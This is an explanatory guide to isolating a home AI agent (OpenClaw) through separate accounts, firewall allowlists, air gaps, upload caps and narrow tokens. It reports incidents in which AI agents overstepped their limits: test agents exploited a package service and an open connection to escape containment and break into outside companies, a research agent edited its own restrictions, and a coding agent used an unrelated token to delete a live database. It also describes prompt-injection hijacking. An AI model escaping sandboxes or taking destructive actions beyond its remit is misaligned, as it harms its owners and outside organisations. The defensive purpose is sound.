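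Even without such features, the agent's computer uses the household's internet connection. A reader of Raspberry Pi's article objected that a hijacked agent could do plenty of damage on the home Wi-Fi, and that most services skip the second login check for logins from the home's internet address. "Most" is probably too strong, but some services do run fewer checks on logins from a familiar address. OpenClaw recommends hardware at home partly because websites accept home internet addresses, and a hijacked agent gets the same advantage.

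### Moving the agent twice

Suppose the owner first sets up the mini-computer like any new family computer:

1. The owner signs in with the same account as on the laptop and accepts the offer to sync documents, photos and passwords.
2. The owner installs OpenClaw and connects it to the household's mailbox with full access.
3. To check on the agent from the sofa, the owner installs a remote-desktop program on both computers.
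4. The owner sends the first message: "sort my inbox".

The agent can do everything it could do on the laptop, which is the trouble with this arrangement. The owner then erases the mini-computer and starts again with fresh accounts:

1. The owner creates an administrator account for maintenance and an ordinary account for the agent, and signs in to no personal account on either.
2. The owner opens a new mailbox for the agent. A rule in the household's mailbox forwards newsletters and school notices to it, but not bank letters or messages for resetting passwords.
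3. The agent gets its own key for the model provider, with a spending limit.
4. The owner copies the documents that need editing into one folder on the mini-computer. The laptop fetches the finished files from there, so it never has to accept a connection.
5. From the mini-computer, the owner tries to open the laptop's shared folders and to log in to it. Both attempts should fail.

In either case, an attacker could take control of the agent through a malicious add-on or an injected instruction. This is what the attacker could then reach:

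| Target | With the owner's accounts | With fresh accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and tax documents | Everything in the synced folders | Only the copies in the agent's folder |
| Private key on the laptop | Readable if it is in a synced folder or if remote desktop leads to the laptop | Out of reach unless the attacker breaks into the laptop over the network |
| Saved passwords | Available if the owner synced them | None of the household's |
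| Bank account | The attacker can try the saved password | No saved login |
| Mail | The whole mailbox, including password resets for other services | The forwarded messages and the agent's own address |
| Agent's memory, conversation logs and model key | All of them | All of them |
| Other devices at home | Open to attack over the network | Open to attack over the network |

Syncing a browser to the AI's computer usually copies passwords but not live sessions. An attacker on that computer would therefore have to log in to the owner's bank account again, and the bank might text a code to the owner's phone. But if the phone forwards text messages to every Mac on the owner's Apple account, the code also arrives on the AI's computer.

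With fresh accounts, the agent can't do everything the household wanted. It can summarise the forwarded mail and draft answers, but it can't tidy the real inbox. The household could instead use permissions to give it limited access to that inbox.

Published setup guides tend to favour the first arrangement. Astropad's *How to set up OpenClaw on Mac mini* gives a "clean wall" between the agent and the owner's private data as the reason for buying a separate Mac. The same guide recommends add-ons that read and send Gmail and click around on the screen, and its author's agent collects sales figures from Stripe and Amazon. A separate Mac keeps the agent away from the files on the author's MacBook but does not protect these accounts. Astropad also sells the remote-desktop program that the guide recommends for both machines.

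### A computer that restarts with nobody there

An always-on agent has to restart automatically after a power cut. But on a Mac, a user's background programs start only after that user logs in, as *How to Make Your Mac Auto-Login So Your AI Assistant Starts Automatically* (2026) explains. A Mac without a screen or keyboard therefore stops at the login window, and the agent stays offline until someone logs in.

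Astropad's remedy is to turn on automatic login and turn off FileVault, the Mac's disk encryption. Both changes are needed because FileVault requires a password at start-up. Apple's *How to log in automatically to a Mac user account* lists FileVault among the reasons automatic login may be unavailable.

Apple warns that automatic login lets anyone into a Mac by restarting it, and advises that the account that logs in automatically should at least not be an administrator's. The danger is greater for an agent's computer than for an ordinary spare Mac, because anyone who can change OpenClaw's settings folder counts as a trusted operator. A burglar or curious visitor could give new instructions to an agent that still has all its logins.

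With FileVault off, Macs with Apple's own processors or its T2 security chip still encrypt the internal disk, but the key depends only on hardware inside that Mac, according to Apple's *Intro to FileVault*. A thief therefore can't read the storage by removing it and connecting it to another computer. But if the thief takes the whole Mac and turns it on, it decrypts the disk and, with automatic login, opens the agent's account.

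For years, an owner who kept FileVault on had to walk to the Mac after every restart to enter the password. Since macOS 26, released in 2025, the owner can instead unlock FileVault over SSH, a text-based way of logging in from another computer. This requires a Mac with Apple's own processor, a network connection, and Remote Login turned on beforehand. Since macOS 26.5, some newer Macs can also start whenever power returns, even if someone had shut them down properly. Geerling (2026) tested this on a 2024 Mac mini in *You can finally power on a Mac remotely*. With FileVault on, somebody still has to enter the password before the agent can run.

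The current version, macOS 27, appears to leave this unchanged. According to Jamf's *WWDC26*, it adds sign-in methods such as one-time codes and QR codes to the FileVault screen on Macs that an organisation manages. All of these still involve a person. In *Automated FileVault unlock via external secret provider in headless server deployment*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a company asked how to unlock unattended Mac minis automatically, and the replies offered only SSH. One reply suggested that another computer might be able to automate the SSH unlock, but that computer would then have to hold the password.

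The trade-off is smaller than most setup guides suggest, because the household can leave FileVault on and type the password from the laptop after a power cut. An inbox agent can be offline for half a day without harm, but a shop that needs overnight stock alerts might decide differently. Restarts for system updates are less of a nuisance because the Mac usually logs in by itself afterwards, though not reliably, according to heise's *Remote Desktop*.

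A Windows PC can unlock its encrypted disk with a key from its security chip, so it can restart unattended, but a thief who takes the whole PC also gets the chip. A Raspberry Pi normally keeps everything on an unencrypted memory card that a visitor could pull out and copy.

Updates are easier to miss on a machine without a screen, because nobody sees the reminders. OpenClaw changes quickly, and *Phase 3*, an unofficial security guide, lists its fixes by version. One group of releases from late February and early March 2026 closed a gap in the sandbox. An agent installed in mid-February and never updated would still have that gap. Updates can also interfere with restarting. In *Automatic Login disabled because FileVault is on*, a user with a screenless Mac mini reports that it stopped logging in automatically, probably after an update. Updating on a fixed day, then restarting while the owner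 is at home, takes care of both problems.

An agent on its own computer can run for hours with nobody watching. Astropad found that agents left running overnight often stopped at a login screen or a pop-up and waited there until morning. A stalled agent only wastes time, but one that deleted files or sent messages all night would go unnoticed for just as long. If someone steals the computer, the owner has to cancel its logins from another device, which is much easier with a list of every account and key the agent holds. That list is short if the owner set up new accounts for the agent.

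### Renting a server instead

A rented server is also a separate machine. The usual kind is a virtual private server (VPS), a VM in a data centre that the customer controls over the internet. It isn't on the home network, so a hijacked agent there can't attack the laptop, printer or router from inside that network. A burglar can't steal the server from the customer's home, and the customer can delete it and start a new one without buying hardware.

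However, a VPS is easier for strangers to reach than a computer at home. A home router normally blocks incoming connections that no device at home has requested, while a VPS usually has its own public address that anyone on the internet can try to connect to. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway in a normal installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. OpenClaw's container images, which are commonly used on servers, start with the gateway open to other machines, and the owner has to add a login. A mistake that would expose the agent to other people on a home network can expose it to the whole internet on a VPS.

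The hosting company also controls the physical computer and could in principle read the agent's disk and memory, unless the agent runs in a confidential VM. Some websites will block the agent because it connects from a data centre. OpenClaw's workaround is to keep the gateway on the server and pair a Mac at home as a node for browsing, but this gives the agent a way to run commands on the home computer, which undoes the main benefit of renting a server.

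The restart problem is worse on rented Macs. With FileVault on, the machine stays locked after every crash until the customer unlocks it. greenmini.host's *FileVault on your hosted Mac Servers* warns that giving the hosting company the password so that its staff can unlock the Mac defeats the purpose of encryption. Another hosting company, vBoxx, requires SSH to be reachable at a public address for remote unlocking, which exposes another login to attack.

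The owner of a rented server also cannot unplug it. To stop it, the owner has to log in to the hosting company's website, which is possible only if the internet connection, the website and the owner's account are all working. If the agent can read the hosting company's password-reset emails, an attacker could use it to take over the hosting account and lock the owner out.

### What each option costs

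The new Mac mini starts at $899 in the United States. The Mac mini started at $599 until May, when Apple raised the price to $799 because of AI demand and a shortage of processors (Welch and Gurman, 2026, *Apple raises Mac Mini's starting price to $799*). Guides that still give the old price, including Astropad's, are out of date.

The other figures are less certain because they come from two unofficial OpenClaw sites. Claw Planet's *Hardware matrix* puts a Raspberry Pi 5 with accessories at about $130, but memory prices have been unstable. The rental and electricity figures below are from the *Hardware Guide*, which assumes $0.12 per kilowatt-hour and an older Mac mini that draws 12 watts.

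| Machine | To buy | To run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spare mini-computer | Nothing | About $26, if it draws 25 watts |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | About $130 | About $5 |
| New Mac mini | $899 | About $13 |
| Rented Linux server | Nothing | About $240–290 |

At these prices, a new Mac mini costs as much as three to four years of renting, while the Raspberry Pi pays for itself within about seven months. Electricity adds little to the cost, even where it is three times as expensive. The hosted model is the larger expense on any of these machines. Astropad estimates $20–80 a month for an agent that processes an inbox every day and does some research and reporting. Running the agent on a spare computer the household already owns adds very little to that bill.

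## Network isolation: firewalls, allowlists and the air gap

With the agent on the mini-computer, the network is its only way to the laptop, and it is also how strangers could reach the agent. A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network connections according to rules. The household needs it for three separate jobs:

- Inbound filtering refuses connections from the internet, so strangers can't give the agent orders.
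- Local filtering keeps the agent's computer away from the laptop, the printer and everything else at home.
- Outbound filtering limits which internet addresses the agent can connect to, so a hijacked agent has fewer ways to send out what it has read or to attack other people's computers.

An ordinary home router usually does only the first.

### What a home router does by default

Most homes have one public internet address that all their devices share. When the laptop opens a website, the router records which device started the connection and sends the reply there. When a stranger's computer tries to connect, the router has no such record, so it has nowhere to send the traffic and drops it. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, every device can have its own public address, and the router needs an explicit rule to block incoming connections. Most home routers have this rule, but the owner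 should check that it is on.

By default, home routers let every device make outgoing connections to any address, because manufacturers don't know which services a household will use and a blocked service looks like a broken router. Devices on the home network can usually reach each other too, because people want to print from a laptop and play music on the speakers.

The owner can also let incoming connections through the router, sometimes without noticing. With port forwarding, the router passes incoming connections for one port, a number that identifies a particular service, to a chosen device. Many routers also support UPnP, which lets any program on the home network open a port without a password. Games and video calls sometimes use UPnP, but an agent could use it too, so the household should turn it off.

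### How many agents are open to strangers

OpenClaw's gateway normally listens on port 18789. A stranger who reaches it may not need any technical skill. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, reports that in January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected apps in the agent's configuration file and make the agent act by typing in its chat window.

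Several companies have counted such agents by scanning the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the control page and found 21,639 instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* found 24,034 instances with a title search, then 40,214 with a search for OpenClaw's browser icon. The summary on the same page uses a live count and lists 42,900 unique addresses in 82 countries. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) used Censys' data to count 63,070 on 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify AI agents, repeats reports of more than 500,000 in the same month.

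| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with one of two earlier product names in the title |
| SecurityScorecard | February | 24,034 | Control pages found by title |
| SecurityScorecard | February | 40,214 | Instances found by their icon |
| SecurityScorecard | Live count | 42,900 | Unique internet addresses |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Services that Censys' scanner recognised as OpenClaw on four ports |
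| *ASTELD* | Late March | Over 500,000 | Other people's reports of internet-facing instances |

The counts differ partly because an icon search finds pages that a title search misses. The scans also ran on different dates, and some counted instances while others counted addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances sat on only 28,663 addresses. The scans also miss agents that their owners reach through a protected tunnel. SecurityScorecard's breakdown of 4,574 addresses by hosting provider adds up to 7,122, so it must have counted some addresses more than once.

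An exposed agent may still be protected. Censys found that most of the control pages it could reach required a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable to remote takeover. That is a better indication of how many were in immediate danger than the number exposed, though SecurityScorecard judged vulnerability partly from version names.

It is unclear whether exposure has risen or fallen since. CyberDesserts reports a 53% drop, but it compares Censys' March count with a peak of 135,000 that SecurityScorecard reported in February. Censys' own count tripled between January and March, but those two figures also came from different searches. I would rely only on the order of magnitude, tens of thousands, and treat the figure of half a million as unconfirmed.

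The companies also disagree about the cause. SecurityScorecard blames OpenClaw's default settings, which it says open the gateway to every network. Censys says that by default only the computer itself can connect to the gateway. Both could be right, because the default differs between ordinary and container installations. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the current version will not start on an open address unless the owner has set up a login.

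Few of these agents seem to be in people's homes. SecurityScorecard found 45% of them on Alibaba Cloud servers, and CyberDesserts found about half on three Chinese cloud providers. This would make sense if home routers block inbound connections reasonably well and rented servers have nothing in front of them to do the same.

A household that runs a local model has a second service to keep private. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), researchers put four decoys of two types on the internet, all made to look like Ollama, a popular program for running local models. About 1,800 addresses contacted each type. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one decoy, so blocking a short list of known scanners would not have kept most visitors out.

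An owner can check on the agent from elsewhere without opening a port on the router. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends keeping the gateway local and reaching it through either an SSH tunnel, which is an encrypted connection that carries the control page, or Tailscale, a service that joins the owner's devices into a private network. It advises against forwarding the gateway's port to the internet.

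None of this stops an email with hidden instructions, because the agent fetches its mail over a connection it opens itself. An attacker can also get in through the owner's browser. In January, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over the agent if the owner clicked a malicious link, even when the gateway accepted only local connections.

### Keeping the agent off the laptop

The simplest way to separate the mini-computer from the laptop is to put the mini-computer on the router's guest network. Devices there can normally use the internet but can't reach the main network. Guest networks are often available only over Wi-Fi, so a mini-computer connected by cable may still be on the main network. The mini-computer should also have no saved password for the main Wi-Fi, because a hijacked agent could use it to switch networks.

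In the arrangement with fresh accounts, the laptop collects finished documents from the mini-computer, but some routers block connections into the guest network as well as out of it. A VLAN (virtual local area network) solves this by dividing one physical network into several, with the router applying rules to the traffic between them. The owner can then let the laptop open connections to the mini-computer but not the other way round. Many routers from internet providers don't offer VLANs, so the household may have to buy a router that does or move the documents through a synced folder that holds nothing else.

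If the agent runs in a VM on the laptop, the firewall rule has to run on the laptop rather than the router. Such a VM usually shares the laptop's network address, so the router can't separate the agent's traffic from the owner's.

OpenClaw can also announce itself to other devices at home, and on a Mac it does so automatically. The default announcement contains little information, but a fuller version includes a file path that reveals the user name. An owner who connects by typing in the gateway's address can turn the announcement off.

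### Where the rules have to run

The easiest firewall rule to set up is one on the agent's own computer. An agent running under an ordinary account can't change the system's firewall, but one with administrator rights can delete the rule, and so can an attacker who gains those rights through a security flaw. A list of forbidden websites in the harness's settings is even weaker if the agent can edit the settings file.

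Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, had to solve this problem in an extreme form. They studied an AI program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, and had to keep it inside their laboratory. They ran it only in VMs and put every rule that mattered on the physical machines underneath, where a program inside a VM could neither see nor change them. Their containment has four layers:

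1. A firewall on the VMs' host blocks all traffic that no rule explicitly allows. It blocks all IPv6 traffic to other networks, whatever the settings inside the VM.
2. Web requests go to a separate machine, which answers from a store of files that the researchers downloaded in advance. The program can install common software this way without any contact with the internet.
3. The laboratory's own servers can't open connections to the internet either, which closes indirect routes, such as name lookups that a server would otherwise pass on.
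4. The program has to ask a service on the host for permission before it starts. This prevents a researcher from launching it on an ordinary laptop by accident, but the researchers don't count it as protection against an attacker.

A watchdog program checks every minute that web traffic still goes to the right machine, and repairs the route if it doesn't. Another program checks the other rules. If a rule is missing, the fourth layer blocks all new starts until someone restores that rule. This is called failing closed, which means that activity stops when the control itself stops working.

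The researchers report that the design held through 15 seven-day runs, although the program repeatedly edited restrictions it found in its own files. The model was fairly small, so this is weaker evidence about the most capable models. In a later review, the researchers found that one of their rules was too loose. It identified traffic by the sender's address, which a program can forge, when it should have used the virtual cable the traffic came through. They rate the gap as minor.

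For the household, the choice looks like this:

| Where the rule runs | What it takes to change it | What it can tell apart | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own computer | Administrator rights on that computer | Individual programs and accounts | An attacker gains those rights |
| The VM's host | A way out of the VM, or the owner's password | The VM from everything else on the laptop | The hypervisor has a flaw, or a program on the laptop passes traffic on |
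| The router | The router's password or a flaw in the router | Devices, but not the programs on them | The computer uses another network, such as a phone's hotspot |

The router is the best place for the mini-computer's rules, because an agent that controls the whole mini-computer still can't edit them without the router's password. But on most home networks any device can open the router's settings page, and owners often leave the factory password in place or save the password in a browser.

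The firewall rules for a VM on a laptop need to be on the laptop itself, where they still apply when it joins another network, such as a hotel's. On Linux, connections to a container pass through Docker's own rules, so a block in the computer's usual firewall may not affect them. OpenClaw's instructions put the block where Docker checks it first and add a second rule for IPv6.

### A rule table for the inbox agent

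An allowlist suits outbound filtering better than a list of forbidden sites, because an attacker can set up a new site in minutes. With a default-deny rule, the firewall refuses every connection that the owner hasn't listed. An agent that only sorts mail and edits documents needs very few:

| Destination | Rule for the mini-computer | What could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Allow encrypted connections to the address where the provider takes requests from programs | Anything the agent can read |
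| Mail server | Allow encrypted connections to the provider of the agent's mailbox | Any message or attachment, to anyone |
| Updates | Allow the update servers for the operating system and OpenClaw, on update day only | Small amounts of data; whole files if the site also takes uploads |
| Name lookups | Allow lookups through the router only | Small pieces of data inside the names |
| Everything else, at home or on the internet, over IPv4 or IPv6 | Refuse, and record the attempt | Nothing, as long as the rule works |

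Owners are most likely to get the update row wrong. Many open-source projects distribute their software through public sites where anyone can open an account and upload files. A permanent rule allowing access to such a site would make it easy for a hijacked agent to upload documents there, so the owner should switch the rule on for an hour and then off again.

Name lookups, which a computer uses to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address, can leak data. The request is passed on to whoever runs that name, so an attacker who owns a name can read what a computer asks about it. The router can block most of these leaks by answering lookups only for names on the allowlist. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that in tests of QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, 80% of attempts to get data out succeeded, and that mail and name lookups were among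 the routes.

The whole table is hard to apply with a basic firewall, because the owner thinks of services by name and the firewall filters by numerical address. Large services change their addresses often, and thousands of unrelated websites can share a single address. A rule that allows the mail provider's address today may therefore block the mailbox next month, or allow somebody else's site. Better routers and small filtering programs can filter by name, usually by reading the site name at the start of an encrypted connection. This works without decrypting anything, but some newer connections hide the name, and the filter then has to refuse them.

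The table also limits what the owner can ask for. If instructions come through a chat app on the phone, the table needs a row for the chat service, which can carry messages out as well as in. Web research is harder to allow, because an agent allowed to open any website can also send data to any website. The owner would have to list the permitted sites one by one or give the research to a second agent that can't see the mail.

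### When a permitted service becomes the way out

Suppose hidden instructions get the agent to mail a tax document to a stranger. The firewall allows it because the traffic looks like any legitimate email, an encrypted connection from the mini-computer to the mail provider. The model provider's address has a similar weakness. All of the provider's customers send requests there, so a filter that checks only the destination can't identify which account receives the data.

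Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used this kind of weakness to reach the internet and break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and ran them in containers with no direct internet connection. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of a package service called Artifactory, which was meant to make direct contact with the outside unnecessary. OpenAI's technical report says that the firewall blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. But agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used its connection instead.

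OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, agents had used a different flaw in the same service to get onto the internet, and in late June they had taken control of the service. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the damaged service offline, removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were using the service to reach the internet again. Fixing individual flaws didn't help for long because the agents could still connect to a service that could connect to the internet.

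OpenAI has since changed its research network in several ways:

- High-risk tests may have no internet access, direct or through another service, except to a store of saved web content.
- Other outbound connections go only to a short list of approved destinations.
- Two independent sets of controls enforce these limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding network, and neither a test nor a hijacked service should be able to change them.
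- High-risk code runs in VMs.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that tests can still reach.
- Monitoring looks for unusual transfers, and automatic probes check that the barriers work.

This is OpenAI's own description of what the changes should achieve, and some of the work was still in progress when it published the report in August. The company had another incident in September, which "What a power switch cannot stop" covers.

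At home, the equivalent of the package service is often a network drive. If the mini-computer can save files there and the drive can sync with the internet, a hijacked agent may be able to get data out through the drive even though the firewall blocks the mini-computer itself. The same goes for a home server, a smart-home hub or a printer that accepts jobs by email. So for each device the agent may reach, the owner should check what that device can reach. This includes the router, which answers the name lookups and needs updates as much as the agent does.

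### What an inspecting proxy adds

A proxy is a go-between that makes connections on another program's behalf. One that inspects content can enforce finer rules than a firewall, but it has to get inside the encryption first:

1. The owner creates a certificate for the proxy and tells the mini-computer to trust it.
2. The agent tries to connect to the mail provider, and the proxy answers in the provider's place with a certificate of its own making.
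3. The proxy decrypts the request and compares it with the owner's rules. It might allow reading mail but refuse attachments, or accept only the household's own key for the model provider.
4. If the request passes, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to the real provider.

The drawback is that all traffic, including private mail and passwords, passes through the proxy in readable form, so an attacker who takes over the proxy gets all of it. The certificate also causes trouble. Guan and colleagues installed theirs on every VM but forgot that a container inside one of them kept its own list of trusted certificates. Secure downloads failed there, so the agent switched to unencrypted ones. Their proxy intercepted those too, but a proxy that covered only encrypted traffic would have missed them. Some apps accept only their maker's certificate and stop working behind any such proxy.

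Even a working proxy can't determine the purpose of a message. It can search for an account number, but it will miss one that the agent has spelled out in words or scrambled. It also can't verify that the accountant's new address really belongs to the accountant. For one household with one inbox agent, a proxy is probably too much work. Filtering by name is much less work, and limits on the mail account itself can prevent some of the same damage. A proxy might be worth the effort for a small office that already has someone to look after its network, or for the user of a product such as OpenShell, whose supervisor already sits between the agent and the network.

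### The air gap

A computer is air-gapped when it has no network connection to any other computer. A computer that uses a hosted model can't be air-gapped, because the harness has to send text to the provider at every step. Allowing the computer to reach only the provider filters its traffic well but still leaves a network connection.

With a local model, an air gap is possible for tasks that don't need a network connection. An agent can't sort a live inbox offline, but it could rename a folder of scanned tax documents and list the missing receipts. Fast hardware is expensive, but the owner can run a job like this overnight on a slower machine if a smaller model is good enough at the task.

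A prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in a scanned letter, could still make an air-gapped agent ruin the files in its folder, but the agent couldn't send them to anyone. If the files are backed up on another computer, the worst likely result is the loss of a night's work.

Wi-Fi and Bluetooth have to be off as well. An agent with administrator rights can turn them back on in the system settings, so removing the wireless card is safer where the computer allows it. Researchers have published ways to get small amounts of data out of computers with no connection, for instance through sound, light or radio emissions, but these generally need harmful software on the machine and a receiver nearby.

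Ordinary maintenance is a much more likely problem. The computer needs updates and new documents, and the owner needs the results. If the owner plugs in a network cable once a month to install updates, a hijacked agent can store data until then and send it once connected. Carrying the updates over on a USB drive avoids the connection, but the drive can bring in harmful files and carry private data back to the laptop.

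Using a separate drive for each direction helps. The owner downloads updates on the laptop, checks that they come from the real developer, copies them to the "in" drive and erases the drive after use. The "out" drive carries only plain documents, which the owner looks through before copying them to the laptop. A recordable disc is stricter than a drive for carrying files in, because the isolated computer normally can't add anything to a disc the laptop has finalised. Each transfer takes a few minutes, and people tend to get careless after a while. A household that needs to carry files every day is probably better off with a filtered connection.

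### Why speed limits protect photos better than passwords

Some routers can limit how fast a device uploads. This slows a transfer without stopping it, so the owner may notice it before it finishes. The limit helps more with larger files because they take longer to upload. The upload time in seconds is the file size in bits (bytes times eight) divided by the speed in bits per second.

The weights of a local model, the numbers that make up the trained network, could plausibly fill a 40 GB file, or 320 billion bits. Copying that file out at 10 Mbit/s (ten million bits per second) takes 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours. A 10 kB password file has only 80,000 bits, so copying it out takes about 22 hours even at 1 bit per second, a rate far too slow for any normal use.

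| What leaves | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 kbit/s | At 1 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password file, 10 kB | Under a hundredth of a second | Under a second | 22 hours |
| Scanned tax documents, 20 MB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 5 years |
| Model weights or photos, 40 GB | 9 hours | 37 days | About 10,000 years |

A limit of 100 kbit/s would be bearable for an inbox agent, which mostly uploads text. A 100 kB request to the model provider would take eight seconds. At that speed, copying the photo collection would take more than a month, which would give the owner time to notice. No usable limit would protect passwords, because an attacker doesn't need the whole password file, and a single 20-character password is 160 bits, which takes less than three minutes to send even at 1 bit per second.

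An AI laboratory has good reason to cap upload speeds, because the weights of its unreleased models are large files that competitors would like to have. A cap protects a household less. Its local model is normally a free download, so the theft of a copy costs nothing, and most of what a thief would want, apart from photos, is small enough to upload quickly even under a cap. Alarms that react to unusually large transfers would also miss these small files.

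### Testing the rules

These rules can be specified correctly but not applied to the network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI's incident had prompted Anthropic to review those tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models didn't need to find a flaw to get onto the internet, because a "configuration error" had left the connection open (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026).

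According to the law firm Lowenstein, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, in an environment that another company provided. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, which limited the harm to Anthropic but did not protect the three organisations at the other end of the open connection.

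Trying to open a public website from inside that environment could have revealed the error. The household can run the same kind of check in about half an hour. The owner should type the commands personally, from the agent's account, rather than ask the agent whether it has internet access, because it may guess.

1. From outside the home, for example from a laptop on a phone's mobile connection, run a port scanner such as Nmap against the home's public address. It should find no open ports, or only those the owner opened on purpose. Repeat this for the mini-computer's IPv6 address if it has one.
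2. From the mini-computer, try to open the laptop, the printer and the router's settings page. All three attempts should fail.
3. Open a website that isn't on the allowlist, first by name and then by numerical address. Try a name lookup through a public lookup service instead of the router. These should fail too, and they should appear in the router's log.
4. Check that the agent can still fetch mail and reach its model. If it can't, the owner will be tempted to switch the whole filter off.
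5. If a proxy or filtering program enforces the rules, stop it. The agent's connections should stop as well. If they continue, the filter doesn't fail closed, and a crash would leave the agent with open access.
6. Restart the router and the mini-computer and repeat the second and third steps, since some rules disappear after a restart.

OpenClaw also has a built-in check, "openclaw security audit", with a more thorough "deep" option. The runbook recommends repeating it after every change to how the gateway can be reached, and making only one such change at a time so that the cause of any new problem is obvious. The whole list is worth repeating after a router update or a change of internet provider.

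If a test shows that the gateway was open to the internet, someone may already have copied the credentials, so closing the port isn't enough. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the owner first makes the gateway local again, switches off the chat channels and command execution, and stops any forwarding. The owner then replaces the gateway's token and the passwords or keys of every connected service, checks the logs for actions nobody asked for, and reopens only the narrowest access the work requires.

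## Permission scoping: accounts, credentials and approvals

A mail provider lets in anyone who presents a valid credential, so the agent's mailbox token works equally well on the laptop, in a VM and on the mini-computer. It also works on a stranger's computer in another country, unless the provider flags the login as suspicious. The agent's actions in the mailbox are therefore limited only by the credential's rights and any checks its requests must pass on the way to the provider.

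Permission scoping means giving an agent only the accounts, data and actions its task needs. This is hard because a credential for one account often gives access to others. Many online services reset passwords by email, so someone who can read a mailbox can often get into the owner's shopping and photo accounts too. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password reset emails to a stranger and then delete them. An attacker who steals the credential can do the same without the agent, using the service's normal interfaces. Microsoft warns that this activity often looks like legitimate automation.

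### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account about 30 hours later. He describes these steps:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a part of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway.
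2. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. Without his knowing it, the token also allowed everything else, including the deletion of live data.
4. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's interface for programs carried it out without asking for confirmation.

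The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The data turned out to be recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

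The two accounts disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full rights. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious and this token got the widest scope. Crane still has a point, because a token for managing the web addresses of live services has to work on the live project, so it needs a limit on what it can do there. Abdelwahab describes such limits only for apps that connect through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an app specific rights on a consent page.

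Railway has since made deletions through this interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already were. This would have saved the database even though the token allowed too much. The household should look for similar protection in its own accounts, such as a bin that keeps deleted mail for a few weeks and a mailbox backup that the agent's credential can't delete. A separate computer would have helped PocketOS only if nobody had copied the token onto it.

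### Separate accounts, narrow tokens and limits

An agent with its own account can access only what someone has shared with it. The owner can see which changes the agent made and can close its account without changing the family's passwords. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) explains that excess rights are a particular problem for agents because they chain actions across several systems without a person approving each step. A separate account does little to limit access if the owner shares the whole document drive and the whole mailbox with it.

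A narrow token limits what the agent can do within an account. A read-only token for a mailbox stops the agent from deleting or sending mail, whether by mistake or because a stranger's message told it to. The agent can still read every message, including password resets and login codes, so read-only access protects the mailbox better than it protects the other accounts that send those messages there.

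Consent pages describe permissions in broad terms, and a single checkbox may cover several of them. The owner can find out what a token allows by using it in an ordinary mail program and trying to send a message and delete one. Asking the agent to do the same is a less reliable test, because it may refuse to send a message that its token would let it send.

Many tokens work until someone cancels them. The one at PocketOS was long-lived and sat in a file on the user's machine. A token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it in an old backup, but it doesn't protect against an agent that needs only nine seconds to do damage. An always-on agent also has to get new tokens while its owner is asleep, usually with a second, longer-lived credential. If that credential is on the same disk, an attacker can take it instead. Railway's newer connection for AI tools avoids leaving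 tokens on the disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses the projects, and the tool receives short-lived tokens for those projects only.

An attacker can also use brief access to set up lasting access. One of Microsoft's examples is a new OAuth consent, which gives another app its own access to the account. After a suspected attack, the owner should therefore check the account's connected apps and, for a mailbox, the forwarding rules.

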